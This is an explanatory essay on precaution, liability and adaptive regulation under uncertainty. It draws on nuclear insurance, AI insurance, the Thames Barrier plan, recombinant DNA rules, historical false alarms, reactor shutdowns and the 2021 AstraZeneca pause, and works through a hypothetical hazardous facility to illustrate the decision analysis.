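Governments have often covered the part of a loss that insurers won't. The American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the total liability for a nuclear accident to $560 million, most of which the government promised to pay. Rasmussen's study began as advice to Congress on whether to extend this law. Operators now carry about $500 million of insurance for each site, and if an accident exceeded that amount, they would all contribute, up to roughly $16 billion in total. In 2024, Congress extended the system for another 40 years.

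The shared fund gives victims more money than most single operators could provide, and gives operators a reason to care about safety at one another's plants. But victims or taxpayers bear any costs above the cap. In 2023 the Japanese government estimated the cost of Fukushima at 23.4 trillion yen, roughly ten times the size of the American fund.

Raju thinks the industry's demand for liability caps shows that it doesn't believe its own figures. If an accident costing $100 billion had a one-in-ten-million chance per year, a fair premium would be only $10,000 a year. Wheatley and colleagues use the same cost and a chance of one in 10,000, which gives $10 million a year for each reactor. Raju's inference is plausible but not conclusive, because a company might trust the lower probability and still refuse a liability that would bankrupt it, just as a homeowner insures against a fire she considers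 very unlikely.

Removing the cap wouldn't necessarily produce more money, because a company can't pay more than it has. Japanese law set no limit on the liability of Fukushima's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, but the company couldn't pay, so the government lent it the money and took control of it in 2012. Suppose the facility's owner has $30 billion in assets and the chance of an accident is one in 2,000 a year. The owner expects to lose $15 million a year, while the expected harm to the public is $5 billion a year. The threat of bankruptcy therefore gives the owner a reason to spend only 0.3% of what preventing the accident is worth to everyone.

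### Insurance for AI

Insurers have begun to treat AI as a possible source of common-cause losses. Thousands of businesses use the same few models, so one fault could lead to thousands of claims at once. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude claims involving AI, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could handle a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at the same time.

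Other firms see a business opportunity. The reinsurer Munich Re has covered failures of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began using the Lloyd's market in London to sell policies that pay when a model, such as a customer-service chatbot, performs worse than agreed. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with safety standards and audits.

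Insurers who inspect their customers could make ordinary AI products safer by charging less to those who fix faults. They can do much less to prevent a catastrophe. An insurer can lose no more than its policy limit, so it has little reason to fund research into harms far above that limit. It also has few past claims on which to base a price.

### What a payout can replace

Money can rebuild a factory, cover lost wages and move a family away from contaminated land. It can support the children of someone who died, but it can't compensate the person who died. A large accident also destroys some of what makes compensation useful. If it kills most of a city, the survivors may have money but no hospital, employer or relatives nearby. After human extinction there would be nobody to pay or be paid, so the threat of a later claim can't deter a company from taking that risk.

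In "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way to make companies pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add damages for the risk the company took. If a system injured 100 people and had a one in 1,000 chance of killing a million, the company would also pay about $10 billion for the 1,000 expected deaths, at the usual valuation of about $10 million per life.

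This would give companies a reason to prevent harms that no court could make them pay for afterwards. But judges would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen, and they would face all the difficulties that Rasmussen's team had. The proposal also works only if smaller accidents come first and someone recognises how much worse they could have been.

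## Acting in stages, with monitoring and triggers

A regulator who can find neither a reliable probability estimate nor an insurer willing to cover the whole loss may still be able to start small and correct mistakes. This adaptive approach works best when the danger grows slowly and someone has the power to act on a warning.

### Learning by doing

In *Adaptive management*, Rist, Campbell and Frost (2013) date the idea to the mid-1970s, when managers of natural resources realised how uncertain their decisions were and grew frustrated with trying to predict the results from models. Carl Walters and Ray Hilborn applied it to fishing in 1976. In 1978 the ecologist C. S. Holling edited the first book on the subject, *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management*.

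A fishery manager who sets the catch so that the same number of fish survive to breed every year will never find out whether a larger breeding stock would produce more fish. To learn that, she would have to cut the catch for several years, and the fishing crews would lose income. Walters and Hilborn called this the dual control problem, because one decision has to produce both good results now and information for later. In *Adaptive management of biological systems*, Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013) distinguish *passive* adaptive managers, who do what currently seems best and learn from the results, from *active* ones, who also choose some actions to reduce their uncertainty.

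American duck hunting is one of the longest-running examples. Since 1995 the US Fish and Wildlife Service has set hunting rules using several rival models of the mallard population. The models differ on whether hunting deaths add to natural deaths or mostly replace them, and on how much crowding reduces breeding. Biologists predict the next spring's population with each model, then count the ducks and give more weight to the models that came closest. The Service uses the new weights to choose the next season's rules.

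In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a general argument against precaution, based on learning by doing. He contrasted *anticipation*, in which officials try to prevent dangers before they appear, with *resilience*, the capacity to cope with dangers once they do. In his view, people discover what is dangerous by trying things, so a society that permits only what it already knows to be safe stops learning. It also spends money on dangers that never appear, and gives up some of the wealth that would have made people healthier and better able to recover from those that do. Wildavsky preferred many small trials by different people, because most of their mistakes would be small.

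The philosopher Robert Goodin had already objected, in an essay on nuclear power, that trial and error is suitable only if the errors will be small, quickly recognised and correctable. An accident at the hypothetical facility would be obvious at once, but neither small nor correctable. Wildavsky accepted that anticipation makes sense when people understand a danger well and can expect it to occur. His argument is most convincing for unforeseeable dangers that will probably be limited, and much less convincing for a single known danger that could kill a million people.

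In *The Need to Account for Uncertainty in Public Decision Making*, the Danish environmental engineer Harremoës (2003) writes that trial and error produced Roman aqueducts and Gothic cathedrals, but also many collapses. One was a bridge over the St Lawrence River at Quebec, which fell during construction in 1907 and killed 75 workers. Its designers had scaled up a Scottish bridge without allowing for the fact that columns can't simply be enlarged in proportion. Harremoës considers adaptive management a good response when people know that they are ignorant, and says they then need flexible solutions, especially if the consequences could be irreversible.

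### The steps, applied to the facility

Westgate and colleagues describe a typical procedure. Managers agree on goals with the people affected, list several options (including doing nothing), and build a model or experiment that will help them interpret the results. Then they act, monitor and adjust. This list doesn't include a trigger fixed in advance or a named person who must respond to it. A fishery manager may be able to do without them, but a regulator of dangerous technology probably can't, because the people who profit from an activity will dispute every warning. For the facility, a fuller procedure might look like this:

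1. The regulator states the rival hypotheses. Either the three safety barriers fail independently, each about once in 100 years (the reassuring theory), or one event always defeats them all (the alarming theory).
2. She starts at a limited scale. She lets the company build 40 test rigs with the same barriers but too little dangerous material to hurt anyone outside.
3. She chooses an indicator that will differ between the theories. Over five years, the rigs should have about six failures of a single barrier if the reassuring theory is true. If the alarming theory is true, no barrier will fail alone, but about two rigs will lose all three barriers at once.
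4. She fixes the trigger. If any rig loses all three barriers together, the company may not open the full facility, or must close it if it is already open.
5. She names an official who has the legal power to enforce this without anyone else's approval.
6. She sets a date for reviewing the results, and for asking whether a third theory fits them better.

The choice of indicator matters most. She would learn almost nothing in time by watching for an accident at the facility itself, because even if the alarming theory is true, the facility has a 95% chance of getting through five years safely. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, five safe years should lower her credence in the alarming theory only from 5% to about 4.8%. After 69 safe years it would still be about 2.6%.

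The test rigs also have a weakness, because a small version may not behave like a large one, as the engineers at Quebec discovered about bridges. If the event that defeats all three barriers is a flood, and the rigs stand on a hill, they will make the facility look safer than it is.

### What the ability to stop is worth

In "Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility" (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a wild area. A government that preserves the area can still develop it later, but development is irreversible. If officials will learn more about the benefits of each choice, preserving the area has an extra value that an ordinary comparison of expected benefits misses. Arrow and Fisher called this *quasi-option value*. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so even a regulator who only adds up expected values should take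 it into account.

Suppose the facility could run for 30 years, the regulator doesn't discount the future, and research will show after five years which theory is right, whether or not the facility is open. At the usual dollar value per death, each year of operation produces a gain of almost $20 billion or a loss of $80 billion, depending on which theory is right.

| Choice | Reassuring theory true (95%) | Alarming theory true (5%) | Expected value |
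|---|---|---|---|
| Start now, and close after five years if the alarming theory is true | $600 billion | −$400 billion | $550 billion |
| Wait five years, and start only if the reassuring theory is true | $500 billion | $0 | $475 billion |
| Start now, with no way to stop | $600 billion | −$2,400 billion | $450 billion |

Starting now is best if the facility can be closed later, and waiting is best if it can't. Being able to close it is worth $100 billion, because that removes a 5% chance of losing $80 billion in each of the final 25 years. The theories, credences and death toll are the same in every row, so whether she should manage the risk adaptively or take the precaution of waiting depends only on reversibility.

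This result depends on the usual price per death. Over the first five years, starting now leads to about 2,500 expected deaths, while waiting gives up $100 billion in benefits. If she would pay more than $40 million to avoid each expected death, she should wait even if she can close the facility later. The result also depends on scientists learning from research rather than from the facility itself. If they could learn nothing until the facility opened, she would know no more after five years of waiting than she did at the start.

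Quasi-option value can also count against a precaution. A country that spends billions on a sea wall can't get the money back if the sea rises less than expected, or if the wall turns out to be in the wrong place. London's flood planners faced this kind of decision.

### The Thames Estuary plan

The Thames Barrier is a row of movable gates in east London that closes against storm surges from the North Sea. Officials began planning it after a surge flooded the east coast in 1953. According to *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (2008), planning and building the barrier and the defences around it took 30 years. Its designers expected it to provide the intended protection until 2030. If the government replaces the barrier too early, it may spend billions of pounds on the wrong design, but if it waits too long, a surge could flood the homes of more than a million people.

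Reeder and Ranger's *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?* explains how the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, prepared its Thames Estuary 2100 plan. The planners started with the defences rather than a climate forecast. They worked out the water levels at which the river walls, the existing Thames Barrier and a modified Barrier would each stop giving enough protection. They thought five metres of sea-level rise would make it difficult to protect London in its current form, and that people might have to leave some areas.

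The planners then listed possible measures for each threshold and arranged them into alternative sequences, or *pathways*. One pathway improves the existing Barrier, and others lead to a new barrier downstream. The planners took 90 centimetres as the most likely rise in extreme water levels by 2100, and tested the pathways against a worst case of 4.2 metres. New modelling later reduced the worst case to 2.7 metres. This didn't change their recommendations for the near future, because all the pathways begin by maintaining and raising the existing defences. They had found a plan for the next few decades without first agreeing on a probability for each amount of sea-level rise.

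The plan depends on *lead time*, the number of years between a decision and a working defence:

*latest date to decide = date when protection runs out − lead time*

A planner can express the same limit as a water level. If the sea rises 4.5 millimetres a year and a new barrier takes 30 years, she must decide by the time the water is about 14 centimetres below the level the old barrier can handle. If the rise later speeds up to 9 millimetres a year, she must decide at 27 centimetres below that level, so a trigger that looked cautious when she set it can turn out to be too late.

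The Environment Agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, storm surges, river flow, the condition of the defences, use of the Barrier, new housing and public attitudes to flooding. Its *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) summarises the first review, from 2016. The sea had risen about 4.5 millimetres a year between 1999 and 2014, slightly faster than the agency had projected, and 98% of the defences were in fair or good condition. But the agency had no data on waves, couldn't accurately measure the mudflats and saltmarsh, and had no results yet on whether councils were planning for floods. It concluded that its timetable was still right and that a much faster rise was unlikely.

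Five years later, the sea was rising faster than ever before in the estuary. University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) gives a rise of up to 1.15 metres by 2100 in the higher scenario. The agency then revised the whole plan, and the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* sets out the new dates:

| Decision or work | Plan of 2012 | Plan of 2023 |
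|---|---|---|
| Raise the defences upstream of the Barrier | By 2065 | By 2050 |
| Choose the long-term option for the Barrier | By 2050 | By 2040 |
| Time needed to plan upgrades downstream | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |

The agency brought forward the choice about the Barrier to leave enough time for planning and approval before construction, so that the chosen option can be working by 2070. The change reflected what it had learned about how slowly it works, as well as about the sea. Its partners also told it that, eleven years after the plan began, they were still unclear about who was responsible for what. At least one correction reduced the work expected, as the agency halved its estimate of the tidal habitat the estuary would lose by 2105, which had been 1,200 hectares.

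Keeping options open costs money. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options. The costs and benefits of four are now so close that the agency has ruled none out. Until it chooses, it has to secure land for all of them along a river where land is in great demand.

The plan is good evidence that a public body can monitor a danger for years and change its own deadlines in response. Whether the government will pay for a new barrier when the time comes is still untested, because nobody has had to make that decision. The Thames is also an unusually favourable case, because the sea rises slowly, a tide gauge measures the rise cheaply, and London already has defences against a surge expected once in 1,000 years. That standard is itself a kind of precautionary limit, and it gives the planners time to adapt.

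### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to the DNA of another. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a common gut bacterium, *E. coli*. Colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two types of experiment until somebody had tried to evaluate the hazards. One would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would combine bacterial DNA with DNA from animal viruses.

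The letter is a clear example of precaution. It was written without evidence that anyone had been harmed or an estimate of how likely harm was. There was also good reason not to start, because an escaped bacterium can multiply and nobody can recall it. Scientists generally complied, although the letter had no legal force.

About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. In the *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975), they agreed that most recombinant DNA research should go ahead behind barriers that matched the estimated danger. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and biological ones, such as strains of bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. They wanted a few experiments to wait for better containment. They also said protection should be stricter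 at the beginning, and scientists should adjust it as methods improved and the risks became clearer.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, turned this advice into rules in June 1976. It defined four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to buildings with airlocks and showers, and three levels of biological containment. It banned six kinds of experiment, including any deliberate release of the new organisms into the environment. A laboratory that broke the rules could lose its funding.

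Researchers then tested how dangerous the experiments were. The standard research strain of *E. coli* had lived in laboratories for decades, and when volunteers swallowed it, it died out in their intestines within days. NIH scientists working in a maximum-containment laboratory put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the live bacteria to mice. The mice didn't become infected, although the virus on its own infects them easily. NIH began relaxing the rules in January 1979. By 1982 scientists could do most of these experiments at the lowest containment level, and NIH had replaced the bans with case-by-case review.

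The order of events resembles the choice to wait in the table above. Scientists stopped while a delay would do little harm, used the time to find out which theory was right, and then went ahead. This worked because they could study the feared harm under containment, but no small-scale test can reproduce a catastrophe that kills a million people. The tests were also better evidence than the absence of an epidemic, which could have been due to either harmless organisms or effective containment.

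People disagree about how far the case generalises. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later thought the alarm had been a mistake, but the tests that proved him right came after the pause. A better criticism is that the scientists mostly judged their own work and left out wider questions, such as biological weapons. The case also doesn't show whether NIH would have tightened its rules if the mice had fallen ill, because it loosened them, as almost every researcher wanted.

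### Few projects meet the definition

Many officials say that they manage adaptively, but far fewer can show it. Westgate and colleagues searched for articles on adaptive management in ecology, fisheries, forestry and conservation, and counted how many described the real thing:

| Stage of the search | Number |
|---|---|
| Articles that mentioned adaptive management | 1,336 |
| Articles that emphasised it | 316 |
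| Articles that claimed to carry it out | 61 |
| Separate projects in those articles | 54 |
| Projects with quantitative results | 27 |
| Projects that also compared results with a model of the system | 13 |

Most of the 13 projects lasted ten years or less, and only nine reported monitoring at regular intervals. Another 58 articles described projects that were still starting up, almost as many as described projects that were under way or finished. Some of the projects still starting up were recent, but others may never have got beyond planning.

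These counts probably understate the practice. The search covered only English-language journals, and park managers who learn from their mistakes have little reason to publish them. It could easily have missed a plan like the one for the Thames. The review also measured whether managers followed the method, but not whether the forests and animals did better as a result. Even so, the finding should make a regulator cautious when a company promises to monitor and adjust, because that promise is easy to make but takes money and staff for decades to carry out.

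Scale is another difficulty. Scientists who manage a woodland can treat some plots and leave others alone for comparison, but those who study floods released from Glen Canyon Dam have only one Colorado River, so they have to infer the effects from models. Anyone who manages a national economy or the global climate has the same problem.

### Triggers without enforcement, and warnings that come late

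A trigger is useful only if somebody acts on it. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer with a mild form of a liver disease, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The US Food and Drug Administration found that earlier volunteers had suffered liver reactions serious enough that the trial's own rules required it to halt, but that the researchers had carried on. The trial had hypotheses, small stages, an indicator and a written trigger, but no independent person who would see the results promptly and stop it.

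In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) think that AI companies' if-then commitments are weakened by commercial pressure and because people may disagree about where a threshold lies or whether anyone has crossed it. A number that an outsider can check, such as the height of a tide, leaves less room for disagreement than a phrase like "a serious increase in risk".

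Some harms also appear too late to serve as a trigger. Suppose a chemical causes a fatal cancer 30 years after exposure, and each year of use exposes 1,000 people who will eventually die of it. If the regulator bans the chemical on the day of the first death, about 30,000 more people will still die. Asbestos followed roughly this pattern. To prevent such deaths, a regulator would have needed to act on an earlier indicator, such as lung damage in laboratory animals, before anyone was visibly ill.

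Waiting for better evidence also makes it harder to act. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies, workers and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. By 1973, for example, refiners and car makers had been designing their products around leaded petrol for half a century.

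The calculation for the facility assumed that officials would close it if the alarming theory proved true. The dilemma makes this less certain, because after five years closure would threaten thousands of jobs and $20 billion a year in income. At $10 million per death, starting now is better than waiting only if officials would be more than 25% likely to close the facility. If the regulator counts each death as twice as bad, the threshold rises to about 78%. She should therefore judge reversibility by what governments have done in similar situations, as well as by whether engineers could switch the facility off.

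Collingridge's own remedy was to choose technologies that people can correct cheaply. A regulator might prefer several small facilities to one large one, license each for five years at a time, and require the company to set aside money for each facility's closure before it opens. Expiring licences help because a facility closes unless the regulator decides to renew its licence. These measures do not remove the danger during the first five years.

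### Who bears the early harm

Learning from mistakes harms some people and benefits others. If the facility opens now, its neighbours face 2,500 expected deaths in the first five years, while people living near later facilities get a safer design. The Thames plan also distributes risk unevenly. In parts of the outer estuary and some areas of west London, the agency will keep the defences as they are and accept that flooding will become more likely. In the outer estuary, this is because there are too few properties to justify the cost. The agency plans to help these communities prepare for more frequent flooding.

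Medicine has the most developed rules for this problem. Researchers must tell volunteers about the risks and get their consent, an independent committee must approve the trial, and in large trials another committee monitors the results and can recommend stopping early. The Gelsinger case shows that researchers can break such rules, but the rules gave investigators a standard for judging the researchers' conduct. The million neighbours can't all consent the way trial volunteers can. The regulator could hold a local vote and offer to buy the homes of those who want to leave, but some people who voted against the facility would still be exposed to it.

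Wildavsky would reply that caution has victims too. If the facility made a new medicine, some patients would die during the five years of waiting, and nobody would know their names, which is a good reason to count them. The quasi-option calculation does so if the $20 billion includes the value of the lives saved. Counting them doesn't mean that the patients and the plant's neighbours have the same complaint. The patients would die of an illness that the regulator failed to prevent, while the neighbours would die in an accident at a plant she had licensed. Some philosophers think this difference matters a great deal, and others think only the number of deaths matters.

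The moral problem is most serious when somebody relies on an accident to bring about better rules. In a paper on how humanity might survive advanced AI, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne suggested that a serious accident is more likely than careful reflection to persuade governments to ban dangerous systems. Vredenburgh agrees that this is likely but objects to relying on an accident as a strategy. She imagines a regulator who wants a ban, knows it lacks political support, and leaves safety rules weak in the hope that an accident will create that support. The regulator would be using the people harmed as a mere means to protect everyone else, because the plan works only if they are hurt.

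She considers a regulator who allows the same weak rules to promote economic growth. The *doctrine of double effect* treats harm that someone intends as worse than harm they merely foresee, and on this doctrine the regulator doesn't use the victims as a means. But nobody then controls how severe the accident is, so it is a matter of luck whether it is bad enough to cause a ban without destroying humanity.

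Vredenburgh's objection applies to a regulator who leaves out an affordable safeguard in order to learn from what happens. It doesn't apply to one who tries to prevent accidents and studies those that happen anyway, because she isn't using the victims as a means. The objection also gives regulators a reason to prefer evidence from events in which nobody was hurt. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots and air traffic controllers report their own errors and near misses, and aviation officials use the reports to find hazards before they cause a crash. The system receives many reports because there are millions of flights a year. A new technology with only a few installations may produce no near misses for years, and its owners may not recognise the first one.

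## What past caution and past delay have cost

Supporters of precaution think governments usually act too late, and critics think governments often restrict things that turn out to be harmless. To test these claims, researchers have reviewed past decisions and counted the mistakes and, in a few cases, the deaths. Their findings depend heavily on which decisions they looked at.

### How to score an old decision

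The outcome alone doesn't show whether a decision was good. At the usual price per death, the regulator of the hypothetical facility should refuse the licence whenever her credence in the alarming theory is above 20%. If her credence is 25%, refusing is the right decision, even though about three in four refusals of this kind will turn out to have been unnecessary.

It is fairer to judge officials by what they knew at the time or could easily have found out. A reviewer can then compare the option they chose with the others they had, including whatever people would use in place of a restricted product, and check whether they changed course when better evidence arrived.

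Looking at many decisions together helps to separate judgement from luck. Suppose officials estimated a 5% chance of serious harm for each of 200 products. If the estimates were accurate, about ten products should later prove harmful. If 60 do, the officials were too complacent, and if none do, they were too alarmed. Agencies seldom keep records of such estimates, so researchers mostly work from cases that people remember.

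### A century of warnings about asbestos

The best-known collection of cases is *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), published by the European Environment Agency, an EU body. It covers the history of 14 hazards, including asbestos, radiation and overfishing, and a second volume in 2013 brought the total to 34. The agency chose authors who had already studied their cases closely and asked them when the first credible scientific warning appeared, what the authorities did and when, what losses that action or inaction caused, and what others can learn from it. According to edie's trade press report *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the authors were to judge by the "spirit of the times" instead of hindsight.

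The agency dates the first clear warning about asbestos to 1898, when British factory inspectors reported that the dust was injuring workers. Britain first required dust controls in asbestos factories 33 years later, in 1931. By 1960, doctors had linked asbestos to lung cancer and to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. Britain banned the last type still in use in 1999, 101 years after the first warning and 39 years after the mesothelioma evidence. The 39-year gap is probably the fairest measure of how slowly officials responded to strong evidence.

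Nobody could have justified a ban in 1898, because asbestos also prevented fires and the warning concerned a few factories. But the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the closing chapter of the first volume, points out that nobody systematically monitored the workers' health between 1898 and the 1920s, although the techniques existed. British officials made a similar mistake with mad cow disease, which scientists identified in 1986. The government kept citing a lack of evidence of danger when it had barely looked for any. Research on whether cows passed the disease to their calves began only in 1989 and eventually showed that they did. In both cases, the first step should have been a study, which would have cost little even if the alarm had been false.

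According to a Dutch estimate in the 2001 volume, the Netherlands would have had about 34,000 fewer asbestos victims if it had banned asbestos in 1965, when the link with mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, instead of in 1993. The volume contains few comparisons like this. Its editors admit that the question about costs was the hardest for the contributors, who were mostly technical experts.

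The larger problem is how the cases were selected. The European Environment Agency describes every case in the first volume as a false negative, a real danger that governments missed at first. Nearly all the early warnings in such a book will have been right, so a reader can't learn from it how many equally credible warnings were wrong, which an official who has just received a warning needs to know.

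The second volume includes some cases of early action. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* counts five such cases among the 34, including European restrictions on genetically modified crops, and presents them as evidence that precaution reduces harm. Many critics of precaution would call the same restrictions an expensive mistake.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

While preparing the first volume, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of false alarms but received no suitable ones. For *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner therefore collected 88 cases that somebody had called overreactions, many from books by critics of regulation.

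In their chapter of the 2013 volume, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner count a case as a false alarm only if a government regulated an activity because of a suspected risk, and later evidence gives "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the activity did not pose that risk. They relied first on international scientific reviews, then on national ones, and on journal articles if there was neither. Only four cases met the definition.

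| Verdict | Number of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were a mass vaccination against swine flu, official reluctance to allow food irradiation, and extra planting of American maize in 1971 in case a plant disease returned.

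The low rate of four false alarms in 88 cases depends on the criteria used. A third of the cases were unsettled, and evidence of safety is hard to obtain. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic". Of the 32 cases they classed as either a real risk or a false alarm, one in eight was a false alarm. Some unsettled cases have since become clearer. In 2024 a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found, with moderate certainty, that mobile phones do not cause brain cancer.

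In *Regulatory False Positives*, the risk analyst Cox (2007) welcomed the idea of the study but objected that its criteria label many highly uncertain risks as real. The published list partly supports his objection, since it counts monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although American and European regulators still allow the flavouring in food.

Requiring government action also leaves out some alarms that did harm. The list classifies Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, as an alarm without regulation. Its manufacturer withdrew it in 1983 because of lawsuits over birth defects, although studies did not support the link. American women then had no approved drug for the condition until the same combination of ingredients returned in 2013. Hansen and Tickner's result is good evidence that critics have often called real or unsettled risks imaginary, but much weaker evidence about how often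 precaution goes wrong.

Steel argues from the historical record for precaution. If governments erred equally in both directions, harmful overreactions should be about as common as harmful delays. He thinks harmful delays have been far more common, so a principle that favors earlier action would correct an existing bias.

A plausible reason for such a bias is that, as the European Environment Agency observes, the costs of prevention are usually immediate and fall on identifiable people, while the costs of inaction are spread out and come later. For example, a company facing a ban will hire lawyers to fight it, but the people who would develop cancer in 30 years don't know who they are. This makes Steel's conclusion believable for slow harms from profitable products, which fill most of the *Late lessons* volumes. It gives less reason to expect delay after a sudden and frightening event, when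 voters demand action.

### Bad luck in 1976

The swine flu scare of 1976 is a useful false alarm to examine because officials left a detailed record. That January, a new flu virus made 12 soldiers ill at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. According to Hansen and Tickner, no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country.

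In December 1976, US officials suspended the swine flu vaccination programme because of a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare illness that can cause paralysis. By then, about 40 million people had been vaccinated against an epidemic that never came, and officials had received reports of 107 cases of the syndrome, six of them fatal.

The epidemic Ford prepared for never came, but a rough calculation suggests that his decision to vaccinate was unlucky more than it was badly judged. At the higher estimate of the side effect, one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, and with about 6% of cases fatal, vaccinating 200 million people would kill about 120. The flu pandemic of 1957 killed about 70,000 Americans. If the vaccine prevented half of such a toll, vaccination would save lives on average as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about one in 300. Few experts in early 1976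 would have put the chance that low.

The officials did make mistakes that were visible at the time. One adviser proposed producing the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared, but the committee never properly discussed this. In a British study, six volunteers given the virus had at most minor symptoms, and a study on monkeys also suggested a mild disease. Storage would have kept the choice open while more evidence arrived, which is the advantage that quasi-option value measures. But the director of the responsible agency had a serious reason to reject storage, since in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had reached patients before the main outbreaks. Preparing the vaccine was therefore a good decision, but starting to inject everyone before a second outbreak was doubtful, and the fact that no epidemic came doesn't settle either judgement.

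### Reactors closed after Fukushima

Economists can sometimes measure the harm a precaution causes by comparing places or times that it affected differently. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down its nuclear reactors and burned more imported fuel. Electricity prices rose by up to 38% in some regions but much less in others, partly because some had relied more on nuclear power. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) used these differences to estimate how prices affected heating and deaths in very cold weather. It estimated that higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which held about 28% of the population. The paper compared this with 1,232 deaths attributed to the evacuation around the plant and concluded that the shutdown had killed more people than the accident.

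That comparison doesn't show whether the shutdown was a mistake, because closing other reactors could not prevent deaths that had already happened. The relevant comparison is with the deaths from future accidents that the shutdown might have prevented. The evacuation was itself a precaution, so the 1,232 deaths attributed to it also count as harm from caution. The 2021 journal version of the study had a more neutral title, and its abstract no longer made the original comparison.

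The finding that using less electricity can kill people seems sound, and other researchers have reached it in a different way. In "Energy Saving May Kill" (2023), Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found that the Japanese government's campaigns to save electricity raised deaths on very hot days, mainly because people used less air conditioning.

Germany also closed eight reactors in 2011, and two more by the end of 2017. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) trained a computer model on hourly data for electricity demand, weather, fuel prices and power plants, then predicted each plant's hourly output with and without the phase-out. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The economists put the cost at $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths caused by air pollution. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear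 phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* takes its death toll from this version of the paper and puts the cost of the extra pollution at $8.7 billion. That is about $8 million per death, so most of the estimated cost depends on the value of a statistical life.

In a revised study published in a journal, Jarvis (2022) and the same co-authors give a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. According to a summary in *Out of phase*, from the research group emLab, the main result holds through 2019, even after allowing for Germany's faster investment in renewable energy.

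Other estimates of the deaths vary widely. A 2025 preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, estimates 5,800 avoidable deaths in total. The campaign group WePlanet (2026) estimates 24,000, assuming that coal replaced 98% of the lost nuclear power until 2023. The figures differ partly because they cover different periods and partly because nobody can observe which plants Germany would have switched off if it had kept more reactors. The hourly model is a better way to estimate this than assuming that coal replaced nearly all the lost power.

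The economists compared the costs with published estimates of accident risk and nuclear waste, and found the benefits of closure much smaller. A calculation with a pessimistic accident rate supports this. A cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year is €300 million to €800 million for each of the ten reactors. If each reactor had a one in 1,900 chance of serious core damage a year, the rate that Raju derived from the world record, closing it would be worth the cost only if an accident did about €570 billion to €1.5 trillion of damage. That is roughly four to ten times the Japanese government's estimate for Fukushima. Germany could also have avoided much of the pollution by closing its coal plants before its reactors. As a way to save lives, the early closures look like a mistake, unless Germans put a very high value on avoiding a rare disaster for its own sake.

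### The vaccine pause of March 2021

In March 2021 more than a dozen European countries stopped giving AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine after reports of unusual blood clots. In "Interrupting vaccination policies can greatly spread SARS-CoV-2 and enhance mortality from COVID-19 disease" (2021), Davide Faranda and four colleagues simulated the epidemic in France and Italy with and without the interruption. They estimated that the interruption caused more deaths from Covid than continued vaccination would have caused from clots, even under their worst assumptions about the clots.

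The estimate came from a rough simulation run when the pause had barely ended, not from a count of deaths. Both countries resumed vaccination after four days, so the pause probably caused few deaths directly. It may have done more harm by reducing confidence in the vaccine, but that effect is hard to separate from the effect of the news about clots.

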